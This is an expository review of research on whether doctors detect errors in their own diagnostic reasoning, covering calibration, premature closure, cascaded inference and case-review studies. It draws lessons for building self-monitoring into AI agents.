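# Do experts sense when their reasoning is going wrong? Evidence from diagnostic error and its lessons for AI agents

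## The belief that experts notice when their reasoning goes wrong

Diagnosis means finding the cause of a patient's complaint, and doctors rarely do it in one step. For example, a doctor might order a brain scan for a patient who has a headache and trouble finding words, see a mass on the scan, order a biopsy that suggests inflamed blood vessels, and choose a drug based on that result. In a chain of reasoning like this, later inferences rely on earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can make every later conclusion wrong, even when each later step is sensible. The neurologist Newman-Toker (2013) reports in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* that typical estimates put the rate of diagnostic error in practice at 10% to 15%.

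AI agents reason in chains too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model (LLM) reasons and plans while tools carry out its actions, such as calling a function or clicking through a website. The result of each action feeds into the next decision. An agent's trajectory is the time-ordered record of its thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt at a task. An early mistake can also ruin an agent's run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), about 70% of the runs that contained a mistake never went on to solve the task.

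Designers who want AI agents to catch mistakes in their own reasoning often take people as the model. They assume that a skilled person senses when a line of thought has stopped being reliable, and pauses. Psychologists call this ability to monitor and control one's own thinking metacognition, and researchers have long measured how well it works in doctors.

### Who makes the assumption

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of this belief in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*. They argue that people and language models both present guesses as if they were facts, but that people limit the damage "imperfectly through hesitation, second-order reasoning, doubt, and social accountability". They grant that these checks fail under time pressure or mental load, and that experts make mistakes too. But they argue that transformers, the networks behind current language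 models, have no comparable layer. They propose adding a control loop that would slow a model down when its internal states become unstable, much as a person pauses when something "feels off". They think models already produce usable warning signs, such as disagreement between repeated samples of an answer, but lack a component that detects those signs and responds.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*. They write that humans "can continuously detect when reasoning becomes unreliable" and correct errors before these spread. They model a monitor for web-search agents on this ability. At each step, the monitor compares how much the retrieved documents disagree with how uncertain the model is in its reasoning. It raises a flag when the two don't match, for instance when the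 documents conflict but the model is very sure. The monitor improved results on several search benchmarks, but the experiments tested only agents, so they are not evidence for the claim about people.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, draw the starkest contrast, claiming that humans have "a self-regulating, uncertainty-sensitive mechanism that supervises judgment formation" and that LLMs have none. For the claim about humans, they cite research on brain systems that detect conflict and error, and the finding that even young children can acknowledge not knowing something. This evidence supports the claim that humans have some such mechanism, but leaves open whether it is accurate enough to stop an expert from going wrong over a long and difficult chain of reasoning.

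*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) presents a more modest version of this belief, in which the human safeguards include new evidence, experiments and debate. These safeguards are largely external. A colleague's objection or a second scan can correct a mistake without the person who made it sensing that anything was wrong, so this version could be true even if experts are poor judges of their own reasoning.

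### Four claims in one

The assumption is that when a skilled person's reasoning becomes unreliable, they notice and change course. This requires four things to be true, and each can fail on its own.

1. A signal of doubt exists. The person has some sense of how sure to be, and it varies from one judgment to the next.
2. The signal is stronger when the person is wrong. A doctor who feels equally uneasy about every patient has doubts, but they carry no information about which diagnoses are mistaken.
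3. The signal grows as the chain weakens. This is accumulating doubt: a fall in confidence along the chain that follows the real fall in the chance of being right. A doctor might be less sure of hard cases than of easy ones from the outset, and still hold the same confidence in a particular case while contrary results come in.
4. The person acts on the signal, by reopening the question, ordering another test or asking someone else.

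Psychologists distinguish between noticing a sign of error and acting on it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, lists the ability to notice errors under metacognitive monitoring and the ability to correct them under metacognitive control. This distinction is useful for understanding how agents fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found contrary evidence in the trajectories of 68 failed runs, and in 19 of those runs an agent explicitly acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged.

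Separating the claims also resolves an apparent contradiction in the medical literature. In their editorial *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy*, Zwaan and Hautz (2019) write that people monitor their own cognitive operations, and that this lets them recognise how confident they are and when to slow down. Yet in their conclusion they write, "Physicians do not know when they are right or wrong". Both statements can be true, because doctors may have, and even use, a sense of confidence that is a poor guide to accuracy.

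### Worry about the patient and doubt about the diagnosis

Doctors do report a feeling that something is off. Whether this supports the assumption depends largely on whether the feeling is about the patient ("something is wrong here") or the doctor's own reasoning ("my diagnosis may be wrong").

The best description of the feeling comes from general practice. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) took 27 Dutch and Belgian general practitioners (GPs) through four rounds of rating and rewording statements until at least 70% agreed on a definition. The GPs defined a "sense of alarm" as an uneasy feeling that arises because the GP is concerned about a possible bad outcome, even without specific indications. They defined a "sense of reassurance" as a secure feeling about how to manage the patient and how the problem will develop, even if the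 GP is unsure of the diagnosis.

Neither feeling measures confidence in a diagnosis. Stolper and colleagues describe the lack of a diagnosis as the essential element of alarm, and the panel agreed that alarm decreases as the diagnosis and the right management become clearer. A GP who settles on a clear explanation would presumably feel the alarm fade even if the diagnosis is wrong. For the feeling to alert GPs to their mistakes, it would have to persist or grow in such cases.

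Worry about a patient can turn into doubt about one's own first reading. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues, 2009), an earlier focus-group study with 28 GPs, describes one doctor who checks whether the complaint and the examination form a consistent picture and, if they don't, asks how to look at it differently. Another doctor felt that something was wrong with a man who had chest tightness but hardly any of the usual signs of a heart attack, and who turned out to be having one. This doctor was right about the danger but had no wrong diagnosis to doubt. Evidence that such worry predicts serious illness would show that GPs can pick out sick patients, but not, on its own, that they can pick out their own mistakes.

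### Calibration and discrimination

Testing whether people feel more doubt when they are wrong requires measuring their confidence, which can be accurate or inaccurate in two different ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. In an example from the 2026 review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, someone who believes that 75% of their answers were right is calibrated if 75% were. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, whatever the general level of confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call it sensitivity and warn that researchers often confuse the two.

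In an invented example, two doctors see the same ten patients, make the same ten diagnoses and get six of them right. They differ only in how sure they say they are.

| Diagnosis | Outcome | Doctor A's confidence | Doctor B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 85% |
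| 7 | wrong | 60% | 85% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 95% |
| Overall | 60% right | 60% on average | 91% on average |

Doctor A has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because A expects four errors in ten diagnoses and makes four, but can't tell which diagnoses are wrong. Doctor B is badly overconfident, but B's confidence ratings are still useful. If B rechecked only the four diagnoses with the lower confidence, B would find three of the four errors.

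Two standard measures express this. One is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Of the six diagnoses Doctor B made at 95% confidence, five were right (83%), a gap of about 12 points. Of the four made at 85% confidence, one was right (25%), a gap of 60 points. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the number of diagnoses, gives an ECE of 31 points. Doctor A's ECE is zero.

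The 2025 paper *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses the simplest measure of discrimination, which is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. Doctor B scores about 6 points and Doctor A scores zero. A more common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Doctor A gets 0.5 and Doctor B gets 0.79.

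An advantage of the AUROC is that a general habit of sounding sure or unsure does not change it. But Fleming and Lau point out that it tends to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, so comparing doctors who saw different cases can be misleading.

Real clinicians can resemble Doctor B. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) asked 898 French-speaking medical students and doctors to judge twelve claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values and to mark how sure they were. The respondents were overconfident as a group, but their median confidence was 88 out of 100 for correct answers and 67 for incorrect ones. The gap was narrower among those who knew more, at 14 points for people with eight correct answers out of twelve, compared with 32.5 points for people with three. The result shows that clinicians can be overconfident and still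 discriminate between their right and wrong answers. It is limited evidence about diagnosis, because the questions were about statistics rather than patients and more than half the respondents were students.

The second claim in the assumption requires discrimination. Calibration matters more for the step from doubt to action. Suppose a hospital asks its doctors to get a second opinion whenever their confidence falls below 80%. Doctor B, whose confidence never drops below 85%, would never ask, so the hospital would not benefit from the information in B's confidence.

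### Premature closure and anchoring

Premature closure and anchoring are two terms for what happens when doubt doesn't lead a doctor to reconsider. Premature closure means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) and found that premature closure was the single most common cause. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information or a first judgment. The two often occur together, but a doctor can anchor on a first impression while still considering other possibilities. An AI agent makes a similar error, early commitment, when it settles on one interpretation or plan near the start of a trajectory and keeps following it.

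The case that Newman-Toker comments on has both. A 44-year-old man had the headache, word-finding trouble and biopsy described above. His doctors made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and gave him steroids and a second drug. He felt better, but repeated scans showed the lesions growing. Four months after his first visit he returned confused and unable to use language properly, and a new biopsy revealed an aggressive brain tumour. A later review found that the "provisional" diagnosis had gradually become "certain", both in the clinicians' minds and in the chart. They had probably given too much weight to his improvement on steroids, which also relieve the swelling around a tumour.

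In this case, confidence rose as the evidence got worse. Part of the failure was in communication. The pathologist had been unsure, but that uncertainty never properly reached the treating team, even during follow-up. A single case, chosen for teaching and reconstructed by people who knew the outcome, can't show how often this happens.

Experiments offer more control. They usually use vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known correct diagnosis. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students twelve vignettes, some without a distracting detail and some with one at the beginning or the end. In one vignette, a 45-year-old lawyer who drinks heavily has pain in the upper abdomen and a liver with an irregular surface. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, but the vignette also mentions an operation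 for prostate cancer five years earlier, which tempts readers to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer. A distraction at the beginning cut the average accuracy score from 0.27 to 0.11, and the students also read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. A distraction at the end lowered accuracy without significantly changing reading time.

Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as premature closure, though they concede that the students may have kept reading only to confirm a first idea. The instructions had also told the students to work quickly. They see premature closure as a result of doctors' confidence in an early hypothesis, rather than as a separate bias. If so, people stop looking for other answers because they no longer doubt the first one, and any inner warning would be weakest when they most needed it. The experiment measured accuracy, errors and time but not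 confidence, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Medicine as a test case

Medicine suits the question well in some respects. Doctors train for years, so a failure is hard to blame on lack of skill. Biopsies, autopsies and the later course of an illness often show what the patient had. Researchers can also give the same vignette to many doctors, ask each for a diagnosis and a confidence level, and score both.

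The main weakness of this belief is that experts may not get the feedback they need to recognize their errors. In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to reconcile Kahneman's work on biased judgment with Klein's on skilled intuition. They concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Doctors often don't get that chance. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that a patient with a wrong diagnosis may never receive the right one, and if someone else does find it, the first doctor may not hear about it. A patient harmed by an error may also avoid the doctor who made it. Zwaan and Hautz add that emergency doctors often don't hear when a ward changes their diagnosis.

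Feedback does seem to help doctors match their confidence to their accuracy. In the randomised experiment *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed twenty chest X-rays with or without feedback, then ten more without any. R², which measured how closely confidence tracked accuracy, was 0.05 in the group that got no feedback, 0.12 among interns told whether they were right, and 0.19 among those also given an explanation. The interns' diagnoses also improved, so it is unclear whether they got better at judging themselves or only at reading X-rays.

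Poor self-monitoring in doctors could therefore come from the conditions under which they learn rather than from a limit of human thought, and it needn't extend to experts who find out within minutes whether they were right. Hindsight can also distort the evidence. Newman-Toker notes that medical records document diagnostic reasoning poorly and that reviewers who know the outcome are prone to bias when they judge whether an error was avoidable. A warning sign that looks obvious afterwards may not have stood out at the time, which is a reason to give more weight to studies that record a doctor's confidence before the doctor learns the answer.

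## How doubt should build up over a chain of inferences, and how people handle it in the laboratory

Testing whether doctors sense their reasoning going wrong requires both a record of their confidence before the answer arrives and a benchmark for how far that confidence should have fallen by then. Probability theory provides a benchmark for simple chains of inference, and psychologists have compared people with it since the 1960s. People do badly in some laboratory tasks and rather well in others, so it matters which of these tasks diagnosis resembles.

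### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a conclusion needs all n of its steps to hold, and each step holds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that they all hold is pⁿ. If p is 0.95, this probability is about 0.60 for ten steps and about 0.36 for twenty.

| Probability that each step holds | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
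| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

This decline is hard to notice while working through the chain. A person who asks "how sure am I of this step?" gets the same answer, 95%, at the second step and at the twentieth, yet from the fourteenth step on, the chain is more likely than not to contain a mistake. Someone could be perfectly calibrated about each step and still be far too sure of the conclusion, unless they also kept a running total of their doubt.

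Real steps are rarely independent. The general rule is to multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given that the first held, and so on down the chain. If ten inferences all depend on one reading of a scan and are otherwise safe, the chain holds with probability 0.95, rather than the 0.60 for independent steps. If the ten mistakes never coincide, their 5% risks add up and the probability drops to 0.50. However the steps depend on each other, the whole chain cannot be more probable than its weakest step, a limit that Johnson and Halpin (1974) emphasise in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*.

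Checks along the way slow the decline. Suppose a check after each step finds and repairs 80% of mistakes and never rejects a correct step. The error rate per step then falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability that all twenty steps in a chain are correct rises from 0.36 to 0.82. But the check must be able to catch mistakes that the original step missed. A doctor who rereads a scan with the same diagnosis in mind may well repeat the mistake, and will be more confident without being much more accurate.

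### Two stages, forwards and backwards

A conclusion can also be true even though the reasoning behind it was wrong, so a full calculation has to include that possibility. In an invented example, a doctor thinks a patient has a certain disease (A) with probability 0.7. The probability that the symptoms will ease on a certain drug (D) is 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The overall probability of D is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

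A doctor who treats A as settled says 0.8. The second step is correct, because 0.8 is the right probability if A is true. The doctor's mistake is ignoring the 0.3 probability that A is false.

Suppose the symptoms don't ease. The probability of that happening with A as the correct diagnosis was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and with one of the alternatives it was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability of A is now 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37, so one failed prediction has made the diagnosis less likely than not. A second independent failure of the same kind would lower it to about 0.13. Doubt should accumulate in this way, but it can't for a doctor who has rounded 0.7 up to 1. The alternatives then start at zero, and multiplication keeps them there whatever happens, so the doctor has to blame the failure on something else, such as the dose.

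How far a result should move the diagnosis depends on how much more likely that result is with one possible diagnosis than with the other. Suppose the improvement on steroids in Newman-Toker's case had a probability of 0.8 with vasculitis and 0.7 with a tumour. Seeing it would feel like confirmation, but it should raise a 0.7 belief in vasculitis only to 0.73.

### Experiments on cascaded inference

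In this kind of problem, which psychologists call multistage or cascaded inference, the output of one inference becomes the input to the next. Much of the early research had a military purpose, because intelligence analysts infer an enemy's plans from its formations, and its formations from scattered reports. Johnson and Halpin, who worked at a US Army research institute, also list medical diagnosis as an example.

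*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes two shortcuts that people might take. In the "as if" strategy, a person treats an uncertain report as perfectly reliable and skips the first stage, as the doctor who says 0.8 does. In the "best guess" strategy, which Johnson takes from Steiger and Gettys (1972), a person focuses on the most likely state at each stage, tends to ignore the others, and then lowers the final estimate somewhat to allow for the uncertainty. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) is about this second strategy. Both strategies tend to make people too sure, though the second leaves them with some doubt.

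Johnson and Halpin tested how people handle longer chains of inference. They gave 18 enlisted men a booklet of 24 problems about an unidentified army division, which could be one of three types. The clue concerned the division itself, a battalion, which required an inference from battalion to division, or a company, which added another stage. The booklet gave the probabilities linking each level to the next. The men responded to how informative the clues and links were, but the further the clue was from the division, the more extreme their estimates became relative to the correct ones. They didn't appreciate how much less informative a chain is than its separate links.

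Johnson's own experiment shows how a rule that sounds reasonable can produce such an error. He recruited 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem involved two urns with opposite mixtures of balls, for example 95 red and 5 blue in one and the reverse in the other. An agent reported the colours drawn from one urn, but told the truth only a stated share of the time. The men had to pick the likelier urn and give the odds in its favour. They picked the wrong urn only once in 1,320 problems, but found the odds harder. Of the 21 men in the analysis, 20 said they had worked out odds from the balls and multiplied them by the agent's reliability.

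Suppose an agent who tells the truth 60% of the time reports a single red ball. If the ball were certainly red, the odds on the mostly red urn would be 19 to 1. The men's rule multiplies these odds by 0.6, giving 11.4 to 1, or 92% confidence. The correct calculation allows for lies. The probability of a "red" report is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 from the mostly red urn and 0.41 from the other, so the true odds are only about 1.4 to 1, or 59% confidence.

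The men's actual odds were mostly too low, however, because they also gave too little weight to strong samples. Johnson and Halpin note that earlier research on single-stage problems had found the same caution. The men lowered their odds as reliability fell, but not fast enough, and at the lowest reliability their odds were generally too high. People can underuse strong direct evidence and still trust evidence too much when it comes through an unreliable link, so these experiments don't show that people are generally overconfident.

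Johnson also cites experiments by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts, who made evidence unreliable by showing it only briefly on a screen. Participants overestimated the evidence most when it would have been powerful if true. The medical equivalent would be a dramatic result from an unreliable test.

### Predicting from uncertain categories

Murphy and Ross studied the same question with everyday categories instead of stated probabilities. In their 1994 experiments, people saw drawings of coloured shapes, grouped by the child who had supposedly made them. They then decided which child had probably drawn a new shape and predicted another of its features. The correct approach is to weigh the drawings of every child who might have made it. But *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012) recounts that people's predictions changed when the properties of the most likely category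 were changed, but not when those of the less likely category were. Even people who had just said they weren't certain of the category made predictions as if only the most likely one were possible.

Ross and Murphy (1996), in *Category-based predictions*, used short stories in which an object could belong to either of two categories, and found that people relied on only one even when the story emphasised the doubt. This bears on the claim that a signal of doubt leads people to change what they do, because people could report the doubt but it had no effect on their next inference.

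Treating the best guess as true seems more like a common habit than a fixed limit of human thought. Much of the early evidence was a failure to find any effect of the less likely category, which is weak evidence that nobody used it. Murphy and Ross (2010), in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, therefore devised a method that could classify individual answers, and found conditions in which people used several categories. In the five experiments by Murphy, Chen and Ross, most people used only the most likely category, but a minority consistently weighed all of them.

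### Noticing a slip, and the feeling of rightness

People can sense their own errors in simpler tasks. Rabbitt (1966), in *Errors and error correction in choice-response tasks*, found that people who pressed a wrong key could correct themselves very quickly, with no outside signal that they had made a mistake. This is probably because the brain is still processing evidence when the finger moves. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, argue that such delays can explain why confidence sometimes doesn't match accuracy. Evidence that arrives too late to shape a choice can still affect how sure the person feels about it. People can catch slips this way because their brains are already processing evidence for the right answer, but a doctor who has never thought of the correct disease has no such late evidence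 to rely on.

For reasoning, the closest equivalent is what Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) call the "feeling of rightness" in *Intuition, reason, and metacognition*. They gave people logic and probability problems, asked for a quick first answer and a rating of how right it felt, and then allowed unlimited time to reconsider. People spent longer rethinking answers that felt less right, and changed them more often. So the feeling guides behaviour, as the assumption about experts requires. But how easily the first answer came to mind consistently predicted how right it felt. Ease is a useful guide when familiar problems have familiar answers. A tempting wrong answer will also come easily and feel right, so the person will have little reason to reconsider it.

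### Carrying confidence from one decision to the next

A few experiments have tested whether confidence in one step affects the next. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (2016), van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues had three people judge the direction of a cloud of moving dots, then judge a second cloud. Participants earned a reward only if both judgments were right, and got no feedback until they had made both. After a wrong first judgment, they were faster and less accurate on the second. In the best-fitting model, the more confident participants were in the first decision, the more evidence they required for the second.

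This is good evidence that people carry doubt from one decision to the next, though it comes from very few participants. The researchers also estimated confidence in the first decision from other trials, because asking for it might have disturbed the second. When people doubted their first decision, they put less effort into the next one. This made sense because they couldn't go back, and a wrong first answer had already lost them the reward. Doctors can go back, so if doubt about an early step made them hurry through the later ones, it would do more harm than good.

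*Environmental dynamics shape perceptual decision bias* found a similar sensitivity to uncertainty. People judging what they saw relied more on their knowledge of the current context when they were surer which context they were in. People in the category experiments failed to do roughly this with stories and drawings. People may carry uncertainty from one inference to the next more readily when they respond to what they see than when they reason in words.

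People's sense of confidence may still be too coarse to track doubt over a long chain. Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo (2016), in *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete*, also used pairs of linked decisions. They found that a model with only two or three levels of confidence predicted the behaviour of nine people better than one with a full range. If the same is true of reasoning, people might not notice a 5% loss at each step until several had built up. This is a guess, because the experiment never went beyond two steps.

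### Adding up failures

The best laboratory evidence for accumulating doubt comes from tasks that give people repeated but ambiguous feedback. *In Gauging and Correcting Errors, Brain Plays Confidence Game* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes one such experiment by Purcell and Kiani. People judged the direction of moving dots and looked at the target that matched it. Every few trials, the correct targets changed without warning, so an error could mean either that the person had misread the dots or that the correct targets had changed. Purcell compares this to the situation of a doctor whose patient gets worse and who must decide whether to try another treatment or revise the diagnosis.

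People used their confidence to decide when to try a new target after an error. If they had been sure of the direction, they switched quickly. If they had been unsure, they treated the error as partial evidence and waited to switch until enough evidence had built up over several trials.

A simplified calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose that after a change, the old targets always fail. If nothing has changed, a person who is 95% sure of the dots should fail only 5% of the time, so a failure is 20 times likelier if the situation has changed. For a person who is 60% sure, a failure is only 2.5 times likelier. The second person needs four failures (2.5⁴ ≈ 39) to have stronger evidence of a change than the first has after one.

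People should also switch sooner when the situation changes more often, and Purcell and Kiani found that they did. By the same logic, doctors who underestimate how often they are wrong will hold on to a diagnosis for too long. To reach even odds that a diagnosis is wrong, a doctor who assumes an error rate of one in a hundred needs evidence eleven times as strong as a doctor who assumes one in ten.

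Monkeys can do this too. In *Hierarchical reasoning by neural circuits in the frontal cortex*, Sarafyazd and Jazayeri (2019) trained two monkeys to judge whether the gap between two flashes was short or long, and to respond according to one of two rules, which swapped without warning. The monkeys were more likely to switch rules after two errors in a row than after one, and after errors on easy judgments than on hard ones. A model that switched with a fixed probability after an error couldn't reproduce this pattern. Recordings and interventions in the monkeys' brains suggested that the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps monitor performance, was directly involved in inferring that the rule had changed.

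People did less well when failure was harder to recognise. In *Beta Oscillations and Pupil-Linked Arousal Regulate the Updating of Cognitive Models*, Marshall, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people a striped patch on each side of a screen and asked which way the patch on their chosen side had rotated. Only one side gave accurate feedback at any time, and that side changed every 5 to 15 trials. Feedback on the other side was random, so people who chose it still succeeded about half the time. The 27 participants in the analysis knew all this and had practised, but they still took an average of 7.4 trials to switch after a change.

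Participants did accumulate doubt. The odds of switching were 56 times higher after a failure than after a success, and another 2.3 times higher if the trial before that had failed too. Their pupils also stayed wider over several trials around a switch, in line with the evidence computed by an ideal-observer model. The difficulty of the latest judgment affected their decision, but Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the difficulty of earlier ones did, though they caution that their analysis may have missed a small effect. People may have remembered that they had failed but not how informative each failure was.

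This task is the closest of the three to medicine because of its random successes. Patients with a wrong diagnosis often improve for a while, because the illness fluctuates or the treatment helps with something else.

### Why some tasks produce doubt and others don't

Feedback is the clearest difference between these groups of experiments. People who switched targets or rules learned after every trial whether they had succeeded, and had hundreds of trials to learn what failure meant, while people who estimated the type of a division had only the probabilities on the page and never found out whether they were wrong. Even plentiful feedback doesn't guarantee that people will adapt. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) describes people as generally poor at adapting when the value of their options changes.

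The tasks people handled well also had short steps and few alternatives. In Purcell and Kiani's experiment, an error had two possible explanations, and participants knew both in advance. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri point out that a doctor facing a bad outcome might question the dose, the medicine, the test result or the choice of test. The doctor may also not have thought of the correct diagnosis, and so may feel that something is wrong without having a better explanation to turn to. *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies* adds that people whose plan fails must choose which of their earlier decisions to investigate.

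Part of the difficulty is memory. People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that more experience with the separate events didn't reduce the overestimation, but memory aids showing their probabilities did. Johnson and Halpin likewise found that intelligence officers identified an enemy's plan earlier when a computer combined their judgments. However, the program also supplied the probabilities for the intermediate stages, which may have given the officers who used it an unfair advantage.

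### Do experts do better?

Most of these participants were students, soldiers or other non-experts working on artificial problems, and experts might have learned to handle chains in their own field. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, tested this with 215 obstetricians and lung specialists, who had earned their medical degrees an average of 27.5 years earlier. The obstetricians read about a baby coming brow first, who would have to turn to a better position and then be born from that position for a vaginal delivery. The lung specialists read about a nodule found by chance and estimated the probability that a biopsy would reveal cancer, which requires that the nodule is cancerous and that the biopsy detects it.

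The doctors estimated the probability of each of the two parts and of the whole. The whole can't be more likely than either part, but 78% of the doctors rated it more likely than at least one of them. Across three surveys, their estimates for the whole averaged 13 to 20 percentage points above the product of their own estimates for the parts. Only one doctor's estimate exactly equalled the product. Years since qualifying made no significant difference, and asking one group for the parts first didn't significantly reduce the errors. Arkes and colleagues concluded that the doctors either didn't know the multiplication rule or didn't recognise when to use it.

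In the first obstetric survey, doctors' estimates of the overall chance ranged from 1% to 93%, so they can't all have been relying on an accurate memory of how often such situations end well. Such a memory could have let experienced doctors skip the multiplication. The surveys are limited evidence, though, because they took two or three minutes online and carried no consequences. In practice, a doctor sees the result of the first step before taking the second, and can reconsider.

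Expertise therefore doesn't seem to prevent the arithmetic error, at least when people have to put numbers on a sequence. It is less clear from this research whether expertise improves the other ability, noticing failures and adding them up. Experts know more of the alternatives and find each step easier, which should make failures more informative to them. But doctors often miss the feedback that this ability seems to need, and they don't always interpret new evidence neutrally once they favour a diagnosis.

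## What case reviews, autopsies and hospital records show

Much of the evidence that doctors stop doubting too soon comes from reviews of real errors, in which researchers read the notes on wrong diagnoses and try to work out where the reasoning failed. These reviews have an advantage over laboratory tasks because the patients and consequences are real, but thin notes and hindsight limit what they can show.

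### Reviews that start from errors

For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 cases of diagnostic error involving specialists in internal medicine. The cases came from voluntary reports, hospital quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that seemed to have contributed to each error.

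The reviewers found nobody at fault in seven of the 100 cases. In the other 93 they counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors played a part in 74 cases and system factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65. Each of the 93 cases had at least one kind of factor, so 46, nearly half of all the errors, must have had both. The most common kind of cognitive problem was faulty synthesis, meaning that doctors had information but put it together wrongly. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty knowledge was uncommon.

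Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, asked doctors to describe diagnostic errors they had made or seen. They gave a short survey to doctors at talks on diagnostic error in 20 US hospitals, mailed it to doctors at two more institutions, and collected 583 usable cases. The doctors had seen others make 68% of these errors and had been directly involved in 30%. Problems with testing accounted for 44% of the errors and problems with the doctor's assessment for 32%. The most common single failure, at 19%, was not considering the right diagnosis or considering it late. That share rose to 24% among the most serious errors and to 46% among missed pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs).

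Assessment may look less important here than in Graber's review partly because Schiff and colleagues assigned each case to one main category, while Graber and colleagues counted every factor. The categories also overlap. A doctor who never thinks of a clot won't order the test for one, and a reviewer could classify that as a failure of testing or of assessment. The survey's questions covered what went wrong, why, and how serious it was, but not how confident anyone had been.

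Both collections consist of errors that somebody noticed and chose to report or investigate. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) avoided this in a Swiss review, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, by taking patients in random order. They examined the records of 347 people admitted to internal medicine wards in five hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 (15%). In 40 of the 52, doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late. In 26, they had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

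Marx and colleagues note that earlier American studies, which concentrated on high-risk patients, reported error rates of 6% to 23%. These rates don't apply to hospital patients in general. One of the studies covered patients who had died or been moved to intensive care, and its co-author Schnipper warns in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release that the study doesn't show how often errors occur overall.

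### Faults in cases that ended well

A list of causes drawn only from errors is also weak because the same faults may be common when the diagnosis is right. Doctors have to stop considering alternatives at some point with almost every patient, and usually nothing goes wrong. To call early closure a cause of error, a reviewer needs to know how often it happens in correctly diagnosed cases.

*Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) makes this kind of comparison. The study included consecutive patients with breathlessness at five Dutch hospitals, whatever their outcome. Experienced internists reviewed 247 records against an agreed description of good practice, looking for faults at each step, such as not ordering a needed test or drawing the wrong conclusion from a result. The findings are rearranged below.

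| | Diagnostic error | No diagnostic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found faults | 28 | 135 | 163 |
| Reviewers found no faults | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| Total | 34 | 213 | 247 |

The reviewers found faults in 82% of the 34 cases with an error, but also in 63% of the cases without one, so reading only the errors could make faults seem more harmful than they were. The error rate was 17% in cases with faults and 7% in cases without, so faults seem to matter, though most did no damage. Sometimes doctors found the right diagnosis before the patient came to harm, and sometimes the treatment for the wrong disease also helped with the missed one. In one case the team probably missed an infection that had spread from the urinary tract, but the patient was already taking antibiotics for something else.

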